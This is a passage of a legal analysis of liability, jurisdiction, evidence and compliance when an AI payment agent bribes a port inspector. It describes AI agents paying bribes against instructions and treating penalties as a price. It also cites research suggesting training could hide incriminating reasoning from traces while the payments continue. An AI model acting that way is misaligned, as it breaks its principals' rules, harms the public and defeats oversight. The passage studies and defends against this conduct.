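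Rakoff held that the exchanges were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect users' data and disclose it to authorities. Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged. The documents were not work product either, because his lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff left open the possibility of a different result if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude.

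A week earlier, a Michigan court had reached a more protective result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Wilson Elser's *Divergent* explains that the court shielded a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT prompts and outputs. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that the court called AI platforms "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose the material to an opponent. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) groups a third decision, *Morgan v. V2X*, with *Warner*.

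The facts explain part of the difference, since Warner was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports. But the courts also disagree about the law, since Rakoff rejected an earlier New York decision that had protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

None of these rulings gives the importer a good reason to withhold the logistics agent's original records. The agent created them while moving freight, not while seeking legal advice or preparing for a case. The importer has a better claim to withhold a later AI review that its lawyers order, especially if the review runs on a system with strong confidentiality terms.

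Experts who use AI to review evidence may have to disclose their prompts. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a plaintiff to produce the AI prompts its expert had used, though the district court put the order on hold, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a district judge's ruling that prompts used to select an expert's documents were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. An expert who uses AI to pick 50 suspicious payments from 20,000 should therefore save the prompts.

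### The duty to keep records, and the temptation not to

A company must preserve relevant records once it knows, or reasonably should know, that litigation is coming. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) explains that under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can tell jurors to draw an adverse inference, or even enter judgment, if a party lost electronic records with intent to deprive its opponent of them. Courts do not appear to have decided yet what steps a company must reasonably take to preserve AI records. Deliberately deleting records in a criminal investigation can also be obstruction.

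Courts have already treated AI logs as ordinary evidence. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all its output logs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025). That December, the court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of anonymized logs, as K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) reports. But the court refused to make *The New York Times* hand over records from its internal AI tool, because they were not relevant to the main issues and reviewing tens of thousands of entries would have been disproportionate. The exchange with the port inspector would clearly be relevant. A demand for the reasoning behind all 20,000 payments would be easier to resist, unless the other side had evidence of a pattern.

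Under these rules, the importer has little reason to store reasoning traces before it expects litigation. Any trace might contain a damaging sentence, and the preservation duty does not require a company to create records it never had. The main legal risk in not storing them is a finding of willful blindness if a manager turned off storage to avoid learning about bribes.

Keeping fewer records also hurts an honest company. Bank records will still show that $4,800 left the account, and the broker or inspector may still have the messages, but the company loses the evidence that no employee told the agent to pay. An importer that blames its software would want the full instructions, the trace and a log of who had opened them.

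A company could instead keep every trace but train its agent not to write anything incriminating. The experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that this training could keep incriminating statements out of the traces without stopping the payments. Investigators should therefore ask how the developer and the deployer trained the agent, as well as what records they kept.

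## Which countries can prosecute a payment made from the cloud

The logistics agent and its logs can be in a country where the importer has no staff or customers. Suppose the agent runs on rented servers in Ireland and uses a model from a developer in California. The importer is a Delaware corporation with a US stock listing and a UK branch, and the port is in a fourth country.

Jurisdiction does not remove the need to prove a guilty mind, so suppose also that a manager deliberately used the agent to pay the inspector $4,800. The table shows which law each connection triggers.

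| Connection | Law it triggers |
|---|---|
| US stock listing | The FCPA's bribery and accounting rules for issuers |
| Delaware incorporation | The FCPA, even if every act takes place abroad |
| UK branch | Section 7 of the Bribery Act |
| Servers in Ireland | Possibly Irish bribery law |
| Developer in California | The FCPA, but only for the developer's own conduct |
| Inspector in the port country | That country's bribery law, for both payer and inspector |

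The port country has the most obvious claim because the inspector sold a decision there. Ireland's claim is the only one that depends on the location of a machine. Its 2018 corruption statute lets Irish courts try bribery that took place partly in Ireland, and a prosecutor could argue that the agent made its offer from there. But nobody in the case lives or works in Ireland, so an Irish prosecutor would have little reason to pursue it.

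### Three classes of defendant under the FCPA

The FCPA's bribery provisions cover three classes of defendant:

- issuers, and the people who act for them
- "domestic concerns", which the U.S. Code defines as US citizens, nationals and residents, and businesses with a US charter or a principal place of business in the United States
- everyone else, but only for what they do "while in the territory of the United States".

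For issuers and domestic concerns, the basic offense requires some use of interstate commerce, which includes communication between the United States and a foreign country. The Justice Department considers it enough to send an email "from, to, or through the United States" or to transfer money from or to a US bank. The port payment would probably qualify because it was in dollars, and international dollar payments usually pass through American banks.

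Since 1998, prosecutors have not needed that link if the defendant is a "United States person" who acted corruptly abroad. The term covers US nationals and companies organized under US law, so the rule applies to the importer wherever its servers are. "United States person" is narrower than "domestic concern". A British citizen who lives in Texas and a Cayman Islands company with its head office in Houston are both domestic concerns, but neither is a United States person.

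International Trade Compliance Update's *Inside the FCPA* (2013) explains that prosecutors must still prove a use of interstate commerce when charging issuers organized abroad or the foreign agents of US companies. According to the Justice Department, 923 foreign companies were registered with the SEC at the end of 2015.

The California developer is a United States person too, so the FCPA applies to it wherever its customers use the model. Prosecutors would still have to prove that it knowingly took part in a bribe.

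### Foreign nationals who stay abroad

Suppose a contractor in France who has never visited the United States set up the AI agent to pay inspectors. If the contractor is legally the importer's agent, the FCPA applies as long as there was some use of interstate commerce. Without that legal relationship, prosecutors might try to charge the contractor with conspiring with the importer's American manager.

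The Second Circuit largely ruled out that approach in the case against Lawrence Hoskins, a British Alstom executive who worked in France and was accused over bribes in Indonesia. As Jenner & Block explains, the court held in 2018 that prosecutors could not use conspiracy to charge a foreign national whom the FCPA itself did not cover. They had to show that Hoskins acted for the US company as its employee, officer or agent, or that he furthered the bribery while in the United States. Judge Gerard Lynch (2018), in *United States of America v. Pierucci (Hoskins)*, agreed with the result but called the case "close and difficult".

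A jury later convicted Hoskins as an agent of the US company, but the trial judge acquitted him on the FCPA charges, and the Second Circuit upheld the acquittal under its control test in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022). Judge Raymond Lohier dissented and would have looked at control over the specific events behind the bribe rather than a general power to fire Hoskins. His approach would make the French contractor easier to charge, since the importer presumably told the contractor what the agent should do.

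The majority's approach does not always protect foreign nationals. Hoskins's money-laundering convictions stood, and at least one trial court in another circuit has rejected the 2018 reasoning on conspiracy.

### Whether a request to a US server is an act in the United States

The phrase "while in the territory of the United States" matters most to foreign companies with no US listing or office. The leading ruling on it concerns a count charging Pankesh Patel, the British managing director of a UK sales agency, with sending a purchase agreement by DHL from the UK to Washington. The U.S. Department of Justice (2009) indicted him after an FBI sting in which an undercover agent posed as a representative of an African defense minister.

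FCPA Professor's *Significant dd-3 Development in Africa Sting Case* (2011) quotes the hearing, where the prosecutor argued that because Patel had already attended a meeting in Washington, the government could also charge him for later acts abroad. Judge Richard Leon asked whether any higher court had ever said so, and the prosecutor could not name one. Leon dismissed the parcel count but kept the count about the meeting. The trial ended in a mistrial a month later.

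A request to a model in California looks much like Patel's parcel. If a Swiss trading company's agent runs in Zurich and sends the inspector's message to a model in California for processing, the data enters the United States, but the company and its employees stay in Switzerland. The statute's wording concerns where the defendant was when it acted rather than where the message arrived.

A prosecutor would have a better argument if the Swiss company ran the whole agent on a rented server in Virginia, because the agent would then write the offer and send the money from the United States. Patel was in Britain when he sent the parcel, but a company has no body, so a court has to locate it by what it does. The defense could reply that software is not a legal agent, that the server belongs to a cloud provider, and that the human briber was in Zurich. It could also argue that cloud providers move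 work between data centers, so a company could come under US criminal law without anyone who works there knowing.

The wording favors the defense, but Judge Leon gave no written opinion, and other courts don't have to follow his ruling. No court appears to have decided whether a foreign company acts "in" the United States when it uses a server there.

Prosecutors have relied on thin links to the United States before. Morgan Lewis' *The Gabon Mistrial* (2011) describes a British company that pleaded guilty in 2004 over a transfer from a London bank to one in Houston, and a South Korean company that pleaded guilty in 2006 after sending payment requests to the United States. Prosecutors have also suggested that an email between two people in the same foreign country is enough if it passes through a US server. When companies plead guilty or settle, courts don't test these theories. Ross (2012),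 in *Extraterritoriality and the FCPA*, describes a Japanese company that at first refused to cooperate because it thought the United States lacked jurisdiction over bribery on the Bonny Island project in Africa, but eventually signed an agreement.

### Foreign companies with a US listing

A US server is a much stronger link if the Swiss company is an issuer, because the issuer offense does not require anyone to be in the United States. In *SEC v. Straub*, the SEC sued three executives of Magyar Telekom, a Hungarian company with US-traded shares, over bribes in Macedonia, alleging that their emails had passed through US servers. The executives said they had not known this, but in 2013 Judge Richard Sullivan held that they did not need to know, because the statute requires a corrupt purpose for the bribe, not for the means of communication.

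This reasoning applies well to AI agents. A company rarely knows which data center handles a given request, and under Sullivan's ruling it would not need to know. Interstate commerce is therefore one of the few elements of the offense that software can satisfy without any human knowing.

*SEC, Hungarian Executives Settle 5-Year FCPA Suit* (Solomon, Vicens and colleagues, 2017) reports that the evidence the parties exchanged included almost no emails that had touched a US server. The SEC switched to arguing that the executives had used the internet through the company's filings on the SEC's public website. Sullivan accepted this because the executives could foresee that their false statements to auditors would end up in those filings, so the link to the US came from the company's US listing.

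Sullivan also ruled that the five-year limit on SEC penalties does not protect a defendant who never enters the United States during those five years. A foreign manager who stayed away to avoid the SEC could therefore still face penalties after five years.

### The Bribery Act and section 250

The importer's UK branch brings it within section 7(5) of the Bribery Act, which covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK. Spencer West's *Failure To Prevent Bribery* (2025) notes that size and turnover do not matter. Under the Ministry of Justice's guidance, a London stock listing does not by itself amount to carrying on business in the UK, and neither does owning a UK subsidiary, since the subsidiary may operate independently. A branch is different because it is part of the importer itself.

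Section 12 makes the offense apply wherever the bribe took place. The shipment needs no link to the UK branch, so the importer could face a British charge over goods bound for Texas.

Section 12 is stricter about the bribery offenses themselves. Either part of the offense must take place in the UK, or the briber must have a "close connection" with the country. British citizens, people who ordinarily live in the UK and companies organized under UK law have that connection. The Delaware importer does not, even though it has a UK branch.

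This affects the senior manager rule in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a company escapes the rule on territorial grounds only if two conditions are met:

- all the conduct took place outside the UK
- the company would not have committed the offense if it had done the same things itself.

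The importer's head of logistics, a British citizen, would be guilty under section 6 if they bribed the inspector while visiting the port. The importer would meet both conditions, because a Delaware company that bribes an official abroad does not commit the section 6 offense. A UK company with the same manager would fail the second condition and be guilty. The importer would also lose its protection if the head of logistics had approved the bribe by email from London.

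Section 7, with its adequate-procedures defense, could still apply to the importer in either case.

### Getting logs from another country

American investigators can often ignore where the logs are stored. If the importer controls records kept in Ireland, a US grand jury can subpoena them from the importer in the United States. Investigators might prefer to go to the cloud provider if they suspect the importer has deleted its own copies.

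The CLOUD Act of 2018 addresses that situation. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether an American warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, after an appeals court had ruled that it could not. The Act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession or control, wherever the data is stored, if investigators have the right warrant or order. Access to the importer's logs therefore depends more on the provider's ties to the United States than on the server's location. The Act would not cover an Irish provider with no American business, and European data-protection law can impose conflicting duties even on an American provider.

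The Act also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send orders directly to American providers. The UK has had one since October 2022 but cannot use it to target US companies, so British prosecutors would have to demand the logs from the importer or ask the US government for help. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not force a US company with no UK business to produce documents it held abroad. The importer would find it hard to rely on that ruling because it has a UK branch.

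Countries without such an agreement mostly depend on mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence. A prosecutor in the port country would send a request through a central authority to its Irish counterpart, and an Irish court could then order the provider to produce the logs. The UN Convention against Corruption provides a legal basis for such requests even if the two countries have no bilateral treaty. It had 187 parties by mid-2020, according to the Justice Department.

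The process is slow. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. If the importer's software deletes messages after 90 days, they could be gone long before an answer arrives, unless the prosecutor quickly gets an order to preserve them.

A country can also refuse to use compulsory powers if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. In the original version B, Irish authorities could decline to seize the logs if the port country punished companies for bribes that their software paid, but Irish law required a human with a guilty mind.

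Prosecutors also need custody of the defendant. They can charge a foreign broker or contractor who is absent, but many countries do not extradite their own citizens. US authorities arrested Hoskins only when he traveled to the U.S. Virgin Islands in 2014.

### Several prosecutions for one payment

The port country, the United States and the UK could all bring charges over the same $4,800 payment. American law does not prevent this, because its ban on double jeopardy does not apply to prosecutions by different sovereigns. English law generally bars prosecution after a foreign conviction or acquittal for the same offense, but a settlement without a conviction gives less certain protection.

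The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention requires countries with overlapping jurisdiction to consult if one of them asks, but it has no rule for deciding which of them should prosecute. In practice, prosecutors often divide large cases. Airbus, for example, settled with France, the UK and the United States on the same day in 2020, for about €3.6 billion in total. The US Justice Department also has a policy against "piling on", under which its prosecutors take account of penalties that other authorities impose.

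No government is likely to organize a joint settlement over $4,800. The importer is at risk because a single agent works at many ports. The 20 or so improper payments it is expected to make each year could involve a dozen countries, each with its own claim and no reason to wait for the others.

A Chinese bill may add to the overlap. Compliance Week's *China’s draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law adds compliance burden on foreign companies* (2026) describes a bill that would cover both Chinese companies that bribe foreign officials and foreign companies that bribe officials in China. It was still a draft in October 2026. Chinese criminal law already prohibits both kinds of bribery, and has prohibited bribing foreign officials since 2011. If the inspector worked at a Chinese port, the importer would be exposed to prosecution whether or not the bill passed.

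### When the server decides the case

The importer would gain almost nothing by moving its agent from Ireland to Singapore. Ireland would lose its claim to jurisdiction and Singapore might gain one, but the claims based on the listing, the Delaware charter, the UK branch and the inspector would remain.

Server location matters more for companies with weaker ties to the prosecuting country. If the Swiss company had a US listing but paid the inspector in euros through European banks, running the model on a California server might count as the use of interstate commerce that the case would otherwise lack. If the company had no listing, a server in Virginia might be its only American link, and the Patel ruling suggests that link would not be enough.

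A server in London could give prosecutors a stronger basis for jurisdiction than one in Virginia. Section 12 of the Bribery Act requires an act in the UK that forms part of the offense, but does not require the briber to be there. If a Swiss manager told an agent on a London server to bribe the inspector, a British prosecutor could argue that sending the offer from London was such an act. Section 7 would not apply to the Swiss company because it has no business in the UK, and the case against the manager would depend on the server's location.

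## What prosecutors and regulators expect of companies

Whichever country brings the case, prosecutors will look at what the importer did to prevent bribes. In the UK, adequate procedures are a full defense to a charge of failing to prevent bribery. In the United States, a compliance program is not a defense, but it affects whether prosecutors charge the company, how much it pays and what it must do afterward.

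### How a compliance program affects the outcome

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives federal prosecutors three basic questions about a company's compliance program: whether it is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Prosecutors look at how the program stood when the offense happened and again when they decide whether to bring charges, so a company that repairs its program after a bribe can still benefit. The answers help determine the form of the case or settlement, the fine, and whether the company must accept an outside monitor.

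The federal Sentencing Guidelines reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance program. A court multiplies a base fine by a range that depends on the company's culpability score. The score starts at 5, which gives a range of 1 to 2 times the base. An effective program takes off three points and lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.8. On a base fine of $1 million, the company would pay $400,000 to $800,000 instead of $1 million to $2 million. The company loses this deduction if it learns of the crime and unreasonably delays reporting it.

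Reporting misconduct early can benefit a company more than the deduction does. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that since March 10, 2026, companies that report their own misconduct in any federal criminal matter may avoid charges entirely. Prosecutors will not impose a monitor on a company that reports and fully cooperates. The company must also put things right. According to Paul Weiss, this includes finding the root cause, disciplining employees and retaining business records.

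According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page, a company has 120 days to report to the department after a whistleblower raises a concern internally, even if the whistleblower has already gone to the department. A company that meets this deadline and the other conditions can expect prosecutors to decline to charge it.

In version B, the importer may have no bribery offense to report, because no human intended the payment. Its lawyers could reasonably hesitate to report the payment, since doing so would give the authorities evidence of false books and weak controls. But a prompt report would make it much harder for prosecutors to argue later that managers had read about the payment and accepted it.

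### The questions about AI

The department added questions about AI to its evaluation guidance in September 2024, after the deputy attorney general asked for them that March, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. None of the questions mentions an AI system that makes payments, but several apply well to the logistics agent.

| What prosecutors ask | The importer's answer |
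|---|---|
| Does the company test whether the technology works as intended? | Yes, but it found 2 improper payments in 2,000 and released the agent anyway |
| Do controls keep the technology to its intended purposes? | The $5,000 limit does not check what a payment is for |
| What baseline of human decision-making does the company use to assess AI? | It would need to know how often its clerks made improper payments |
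| How quickly can it detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values? | Within about three months |
| Does it spend far more on technology for making money than on technology for detecting risks? | Software makes 20,000 payments a year, and people read its messages four times a year |

The last question concerns technology in general. Some of the older questions also apply directly, such as how the company funded the misconduct, whether its vendors went through the normal selection process, and whether it missed earlier warnings.

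Other parts of the guidance assume that a human uses AI as a tool. Prosecutors ask about misuse by "company insiders" and how the company trains employees to use AI. They also ask whether "gatekeepers", the people with authority to approve payments, know what misconduct to look for and when to raise a concern. The importer's AI agent fills that role for payments under $5,000. Hotlines, discipline and bonus recovery don't work on software, but the importer can apply them to the people who released and supervised the agent.

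The guidance defines AI in a footnote to include fully autonomous systems and systems that operate without human oversight. But most of its questions are about employees who might break the law, so a prosecutor has to adapt them to an agent that pays on its own.

### The December 2026 memo

The September 2024 text appears to be the latest version of the evaluation guidance. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, March 2026) still advised companies on it. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo that supplements the guidance and directly addresses delegation to AI. The memo uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a September executive order told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The definition is broad enough to cover ordinary business software.

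In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) quotes the memo's starting point: "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." Unexpected behavior by a system does not by itself create criminal liability, and poor controls do not necessarily prove a guilty state of mind. This supports the view that version B falls outside the bribery offenses. Delegating the task does not protect a company if responsible people took part with the required intent or knowledge.

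Prosecutors must examine what the company allowed the AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risk. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a program works. The importer's spending limit and its instruction to "never pay officials" are controls of these kinds. Prosecutors may still give credit to a program that concentrates on the main risks, even if it fails to prevent a crime.

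The memo also gives companies a reason to keep records they might prefer not to have. Prosecutors will ask whether the records allow "a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the system did. For example, an importer that chose zero data retention, where the model's provider does not store prompts and outputs, would have to explain why that was reasonable for an agent that pays port charges, and what other evidence it kept.

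The memo creates no new legal duties and does not prescribe how companies keep records. An importer that stores no reasoning traces therefore breaks no rule, but it risks losing credit for its program. The Department of Justice (2026) also published a statement by Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its AI task force, urging companies to limit agents' authority, welcome independent testing and monitor the agents' effects in real time, which a quarterly review does not do.

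### Enforcement since 2025

These expectations matter less if nobody enforces the law. On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on new FCPA investigations, though the attorney general could make exceptions. On June 9, Blanche, then deputy attorney general, issued guidelines for resuming them. He directed prosecutors to prioritize cases involving cartels, harm to US competitors, national security or serious misconduct over routine business practices, and to focus on individuals' crimes rather than attribute vague wrongdoing to a corporate structure. The Justice Department's FCPA unit reportedly shrank to about 12 prosecutors.

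Corporate enforcement has weakened more generally. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and earlier settlements. The count covers all kinds of corporate misconduct, so it does not show how many bribery cases ended. In October 2026 the department told prosecutors handling corporate fraud cases to give great weight to factors such as harm to government programs, threats to national security and immigration offenses, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. A $4,800 payment to a foreign port inspector would not fit any of these factors.

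Cases against individuals have continued. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes four recent results:

- **August:** a jury convicted Asante Berko, a former investment banker, of FCPA and money-laundering offenses over a plan to bribe Ghanaian officials for a power plant contract. In October the judge refused to overturn the verdict.
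- **September:** Alex Saab pleaded guilty to money laundering in a case about Venezuelan food and medicine contracts.
- **October 21:** Charles Finkel pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the FCPA. Prosecutors say the scheme paid a Brazilian tax official more than $14 million in over 70 payments.
- **October 30:** Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet, pleaded guilty to an FCPA conspiracy. His employer had settled in 2012.

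The payments in Finkel's case averaged about $200,000, roughly 40 times the port payment. The evidence against Berko included his recorded statements and his emails with colleagues. Version B lacks that kind of proof of human intent. The payments made by an importer's agent may be too small and impersonal to interest prosecutors for now, but the five-year limit on FCPA bribery charges is longer than a presidential term, so a later administration could still bring them. Jensen's case also shows how long charges can last once filed.

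Tysen Duva, the head of the department's Criminal Division, said at a conference in October 2026 that it was critically important for boards and senior executives to fund compliance well (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*).

A June 2026 executive order on AI agents does little to change the outlook for bribery enforcement. According to Baker McKenzie, it directs the Justice Department to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents "to unlawfully access data or information". That might matter if someone used an agent to break into a port's release system, but not if an agent pays an inspector.

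States can act while federal prosecutors hold back. In April 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, warned businesses that bribing foreign officials was still illegal and that the state could treat FCPA violations as violations of its Unfair Competition Law. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if the state proved 20 improper payments and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum would be $50,000. The state would still have to prove the FCPA violations, so in version B a claim based on bribery alone would face the same difficulty in proving intent.

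### The Serious Fraud Office and the Financial Conduct Authority

The UK's Serious Fraud Office also evaluates compliance programs. Its guidance, updated in November 2025, covers decisions on whether to prosecute, whether to offer a deferred prosecution agreement and on what terms, and whether a company has a defense. In separate guidance from April 2025, the office commits to inviting a company that promptly reports itself and fully cooperates to negotiate such an agreement, except in exceptional circumstances. This commitment is most useful to the importer in version A, where a human broker may have committed the underlying bribery and the importer's procedures look weak.

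The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks and payment companies rather than importers, so it affects the port example mainly through whoever provides the agent's account or card. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that the FCA would apply its existing rules to AI agents (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Those rules include the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a financial firm's business. In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether payments by agents need new rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026).

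Those rules may do little about bribery. Pinsent Masons quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that the biggest issues are how users authorize agents to make many transactions and who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent ones. The port payment was within the agent's limit, so a bank that checked only for authorization would let it through.

### What the importer should change

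The importer should start with the risk assessment it should have made before release, and concentrate its testing on stopped shipments. If it runs 300 tests in which a certificate is missing and an official or broker hints at a payment, and the agent never pays improperly, the importer can be about 95% confident that the agent would do so in fewer than 1% of such cases, provided the tests resemble real events. With the 40 such shipments a year assumed earlier, that would mean less than one improper payment every two years on average. If the importer instead tested ordinary payments at random, it would need about 60,000 clean tests to show with the same confidence that it could expect fewer than one improper payment among all 20,000.

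The importer should then screen recipients. Federal prosecutors ask whether a company knows why it needs a third party, whether the contract describes the work, and whether the price matches the work. An agent that hires a broker at midnight cannot answer those questions, which is another reason to limit the agent to brokers an employee has vetted. Screening would probably also stop a payment to the inspector's personal account in version B, but not the credit in version C, because a port authority is a legitimate recipient. The importer would need to match each payment to the port with a published charge.

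Human approval should depend on risk as well as amount. If the importer lowered the limit to $1,000, the agent could avoid approval by splitting the $4,800 into five payments of $960. A better rule would hold a payment of any size for approval if it involves a stopped shipment, a new recipient or a message about an official.

Someone also has to read the logs more often. At 20 improper payments a year, about five can occur between quarterly reviews, but on average fewer than one between weekly reviews. A named employee should be able to cancel the agent's access at the bank or card company, so that stopping further bribes doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. The importer could suspend only port charges and let the agent keep paying for fuel. If managers had to stop all payments, they might hesitate, because every held shipment costs $12,000 a day.

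### How much human review is worth paying for

Soltes's objection to constant human review, reported by Harvard Gazette, applies to a company that checks every decision, which none of the guidance above requires. If the risk rules held 1,000 payments a year for human review, at five minutes each, the review would take about 83 hours, and the agent would still make 95% of its payments alone.

Selective review works only if the rules select the right payments. Suppose they flag 18 of 20 improper payments and leave the other two among 19,000 unflagged ones. If a reviewer also reads a random 1% of the unflagged payments, the chance of finding either improper one is only about 2%. Random checks are better at detecting widespread problems. If 2% of the unflagged payments became improper, perhaps after a change of model, the same sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one. The reviewer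 must also stay alert, which is difficult when more than 98% of the held payments are harmless.

Review also affects who can be guilty. An employee who reads the broker's message about the inspector and approves the fee supplies the knowledge that was missing when the agent acted alone. This is a good reason to train reviewers, but it also gives a cynical company a reason not to have any. The Justice Department's guidance only partly removes that incentive, because credit for a good program is valuable to a company that faces criminal liability, and in version B the importer may face none for the bribe. In that case, its duty to maintain accounting controls is a stronger legal reason to pay for those 83 hours than the prospect of credit.

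## Proposals for changing the law and the payment systems

Several proposals would close the gap in version B by making companies or their managers legally responsible for an AI agent's payments, even without proof that a human intended a bribe. Payment companies are also building controls that could block some of these payments.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm by AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' computer systems. In response, Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposed a new corporate offense modeled on the UK offense of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that:

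- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

Nobody would have to prove that the software knew or intended anything. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe calls this, in substance, a negligence offense with a reversed burden of proof.

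The importer would have a weak defense in version B because it saw the test results and changed nothing. But the case might fail before the defense mattered, because the harm might not reach the threshold. Slabe does not suggest a figure for the threshold, and the dangers he describes include attacks on hospitals and power grids. A bribe damages public trust in the port's certificates, but that damage is hard to measure in money. Even if a court counted the bribes as the harm and added up a year of them, the total would be only $96,000. Harm would be even harder to show in version C, where a public body received the money.

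The words "developed and deployed" are another obstacle, because the importer deployed the agent but another company developed the model. Read literally, the offense fits that developer better than the importer, even though the importer knew about the failed tests. Legislators could fix this by writing "developed or deployed".

Slabe based the offense on harm so that prosecutors would not have to fit software's conduct to the elements of an existing crime. That works for hacking, but bribery is a crime whether or not anyone can measure the damage. A legislature could count any payment to an official as sufficient harm, but it would then have to define an improper payment without reference to the payer's intent, which is the problem Slabe's approach was meant to avoid.

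Slabe prefers a new offense to Diamantis's idea of treating software as an employee, partly because respondeat superior ignores the quality of a company's safeguards. He points out that Congress has already made one compliance failure a crime. TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea concerned its failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. That crime requires willfulness, so it is only a partial precedent.

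### Treating the agent as an associated person

A narrower change would amend section 8 of the UK Bribery Act so that a company's AI agent counts as an associated person. Section 7 could then apply to software that pays bribes for the company, as it already does to employees and brokers. The offence would have no harm threshold, and the company that uses the agent would be liable.

Section 7 also depends on the associated person's guilt, so Parliament would need a second clause. That clause could treat the agent's payment as a bribe if a human who made the same payment with the same information would be guilty. In version B, a clerk who paid after reading the inspector's messages would have no good defense, so the importer would have to prove that it had adequate procedures.

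It would still be doubtful whether the law covered version C, because prosecutors would have to rely on the untested argument that the port authority is the person who performed improperly. To be sure of covering it, Parliament would also have to mention payments that influence a public body's software.

Critics could object that the second clause asks jurors to invent a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay would reply that the law already imputes intent, and even uses fictions about it, when that serves a purpose. A more modest reply is that the company would be guilty of failing to prevent a bribe, not of intending one, and could escape conviction by showing that it had good controls. The clause would also protect a company whose agent was deceived. If the inspector had posed as a trucking firm, for example, a human who knew only what the agent knew would have been innocent.

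### Strict liability in tort

Strict liability means that a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbor's blasting and an attack by a neighbor's pet tiger. Courts apply the rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil would treat frontier AI development as one of these activities.

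*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says courts could extend the rule themselves, or state legislatures could tell them to apply it to specified AI harms. Weil's plan also includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

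A tort claim requires an injured plaintiff. Suppose the missing certificate was for pest treatment, and the cargo infected orchards near the port. The farmers in version B or C might recover their losses without proving carelessness, though Weil's proposal is aimed at the model's developer rather than the importer. If the cargo was harmless, a competitor whose shipment waited longer might have a small claim, but most people harmed by the corruption would have no claim.

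Software that pays freight bills is also common, and it isn't dangerous in the way that explosives are. A legislature could still impose strict liability by listing bribery among the harms that trigger it, but someone who had suffered a loss would have to sue.

### Civil penalties without proof of fault

With a civil penalty, a regulator could fine any company whose software paid an official for a decision, whatever its employees knew. No injured party would have to sue. Ayres and Balkin explain in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules that don't depend on intention are appealing because people might otherwise gain immunity by using AI.

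The exchange with the inspector would be enough to prove the case in version B. Covering version C would require broader wording, such as a ban on paying a public body anything beyond its published charges in return for a decision.

An agent could treat a small penalty as the price of paying a bribe, as some of the purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested did. Suppose the $4,800 bribe avoids three days of delay that would have cost the importer $36,000, for a net gain of $31,200. If regulators catch one such payment in ten, the penalty must exceed $312,000 for each payment caught to make bribery unprofitable, which is harsh for a careful company. If mandatory reporting raised the detection rate to one in two, a penalty just above $62,400 would be enough.

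### Why strict criminal liability is harder to justify

Slabe accepts strict liability in tort and for regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline, but not for serious crimes. The Supreme Court has largely limited strict criminal liability to public welfare offenses and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Slabe adds that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and could discourage useful work.

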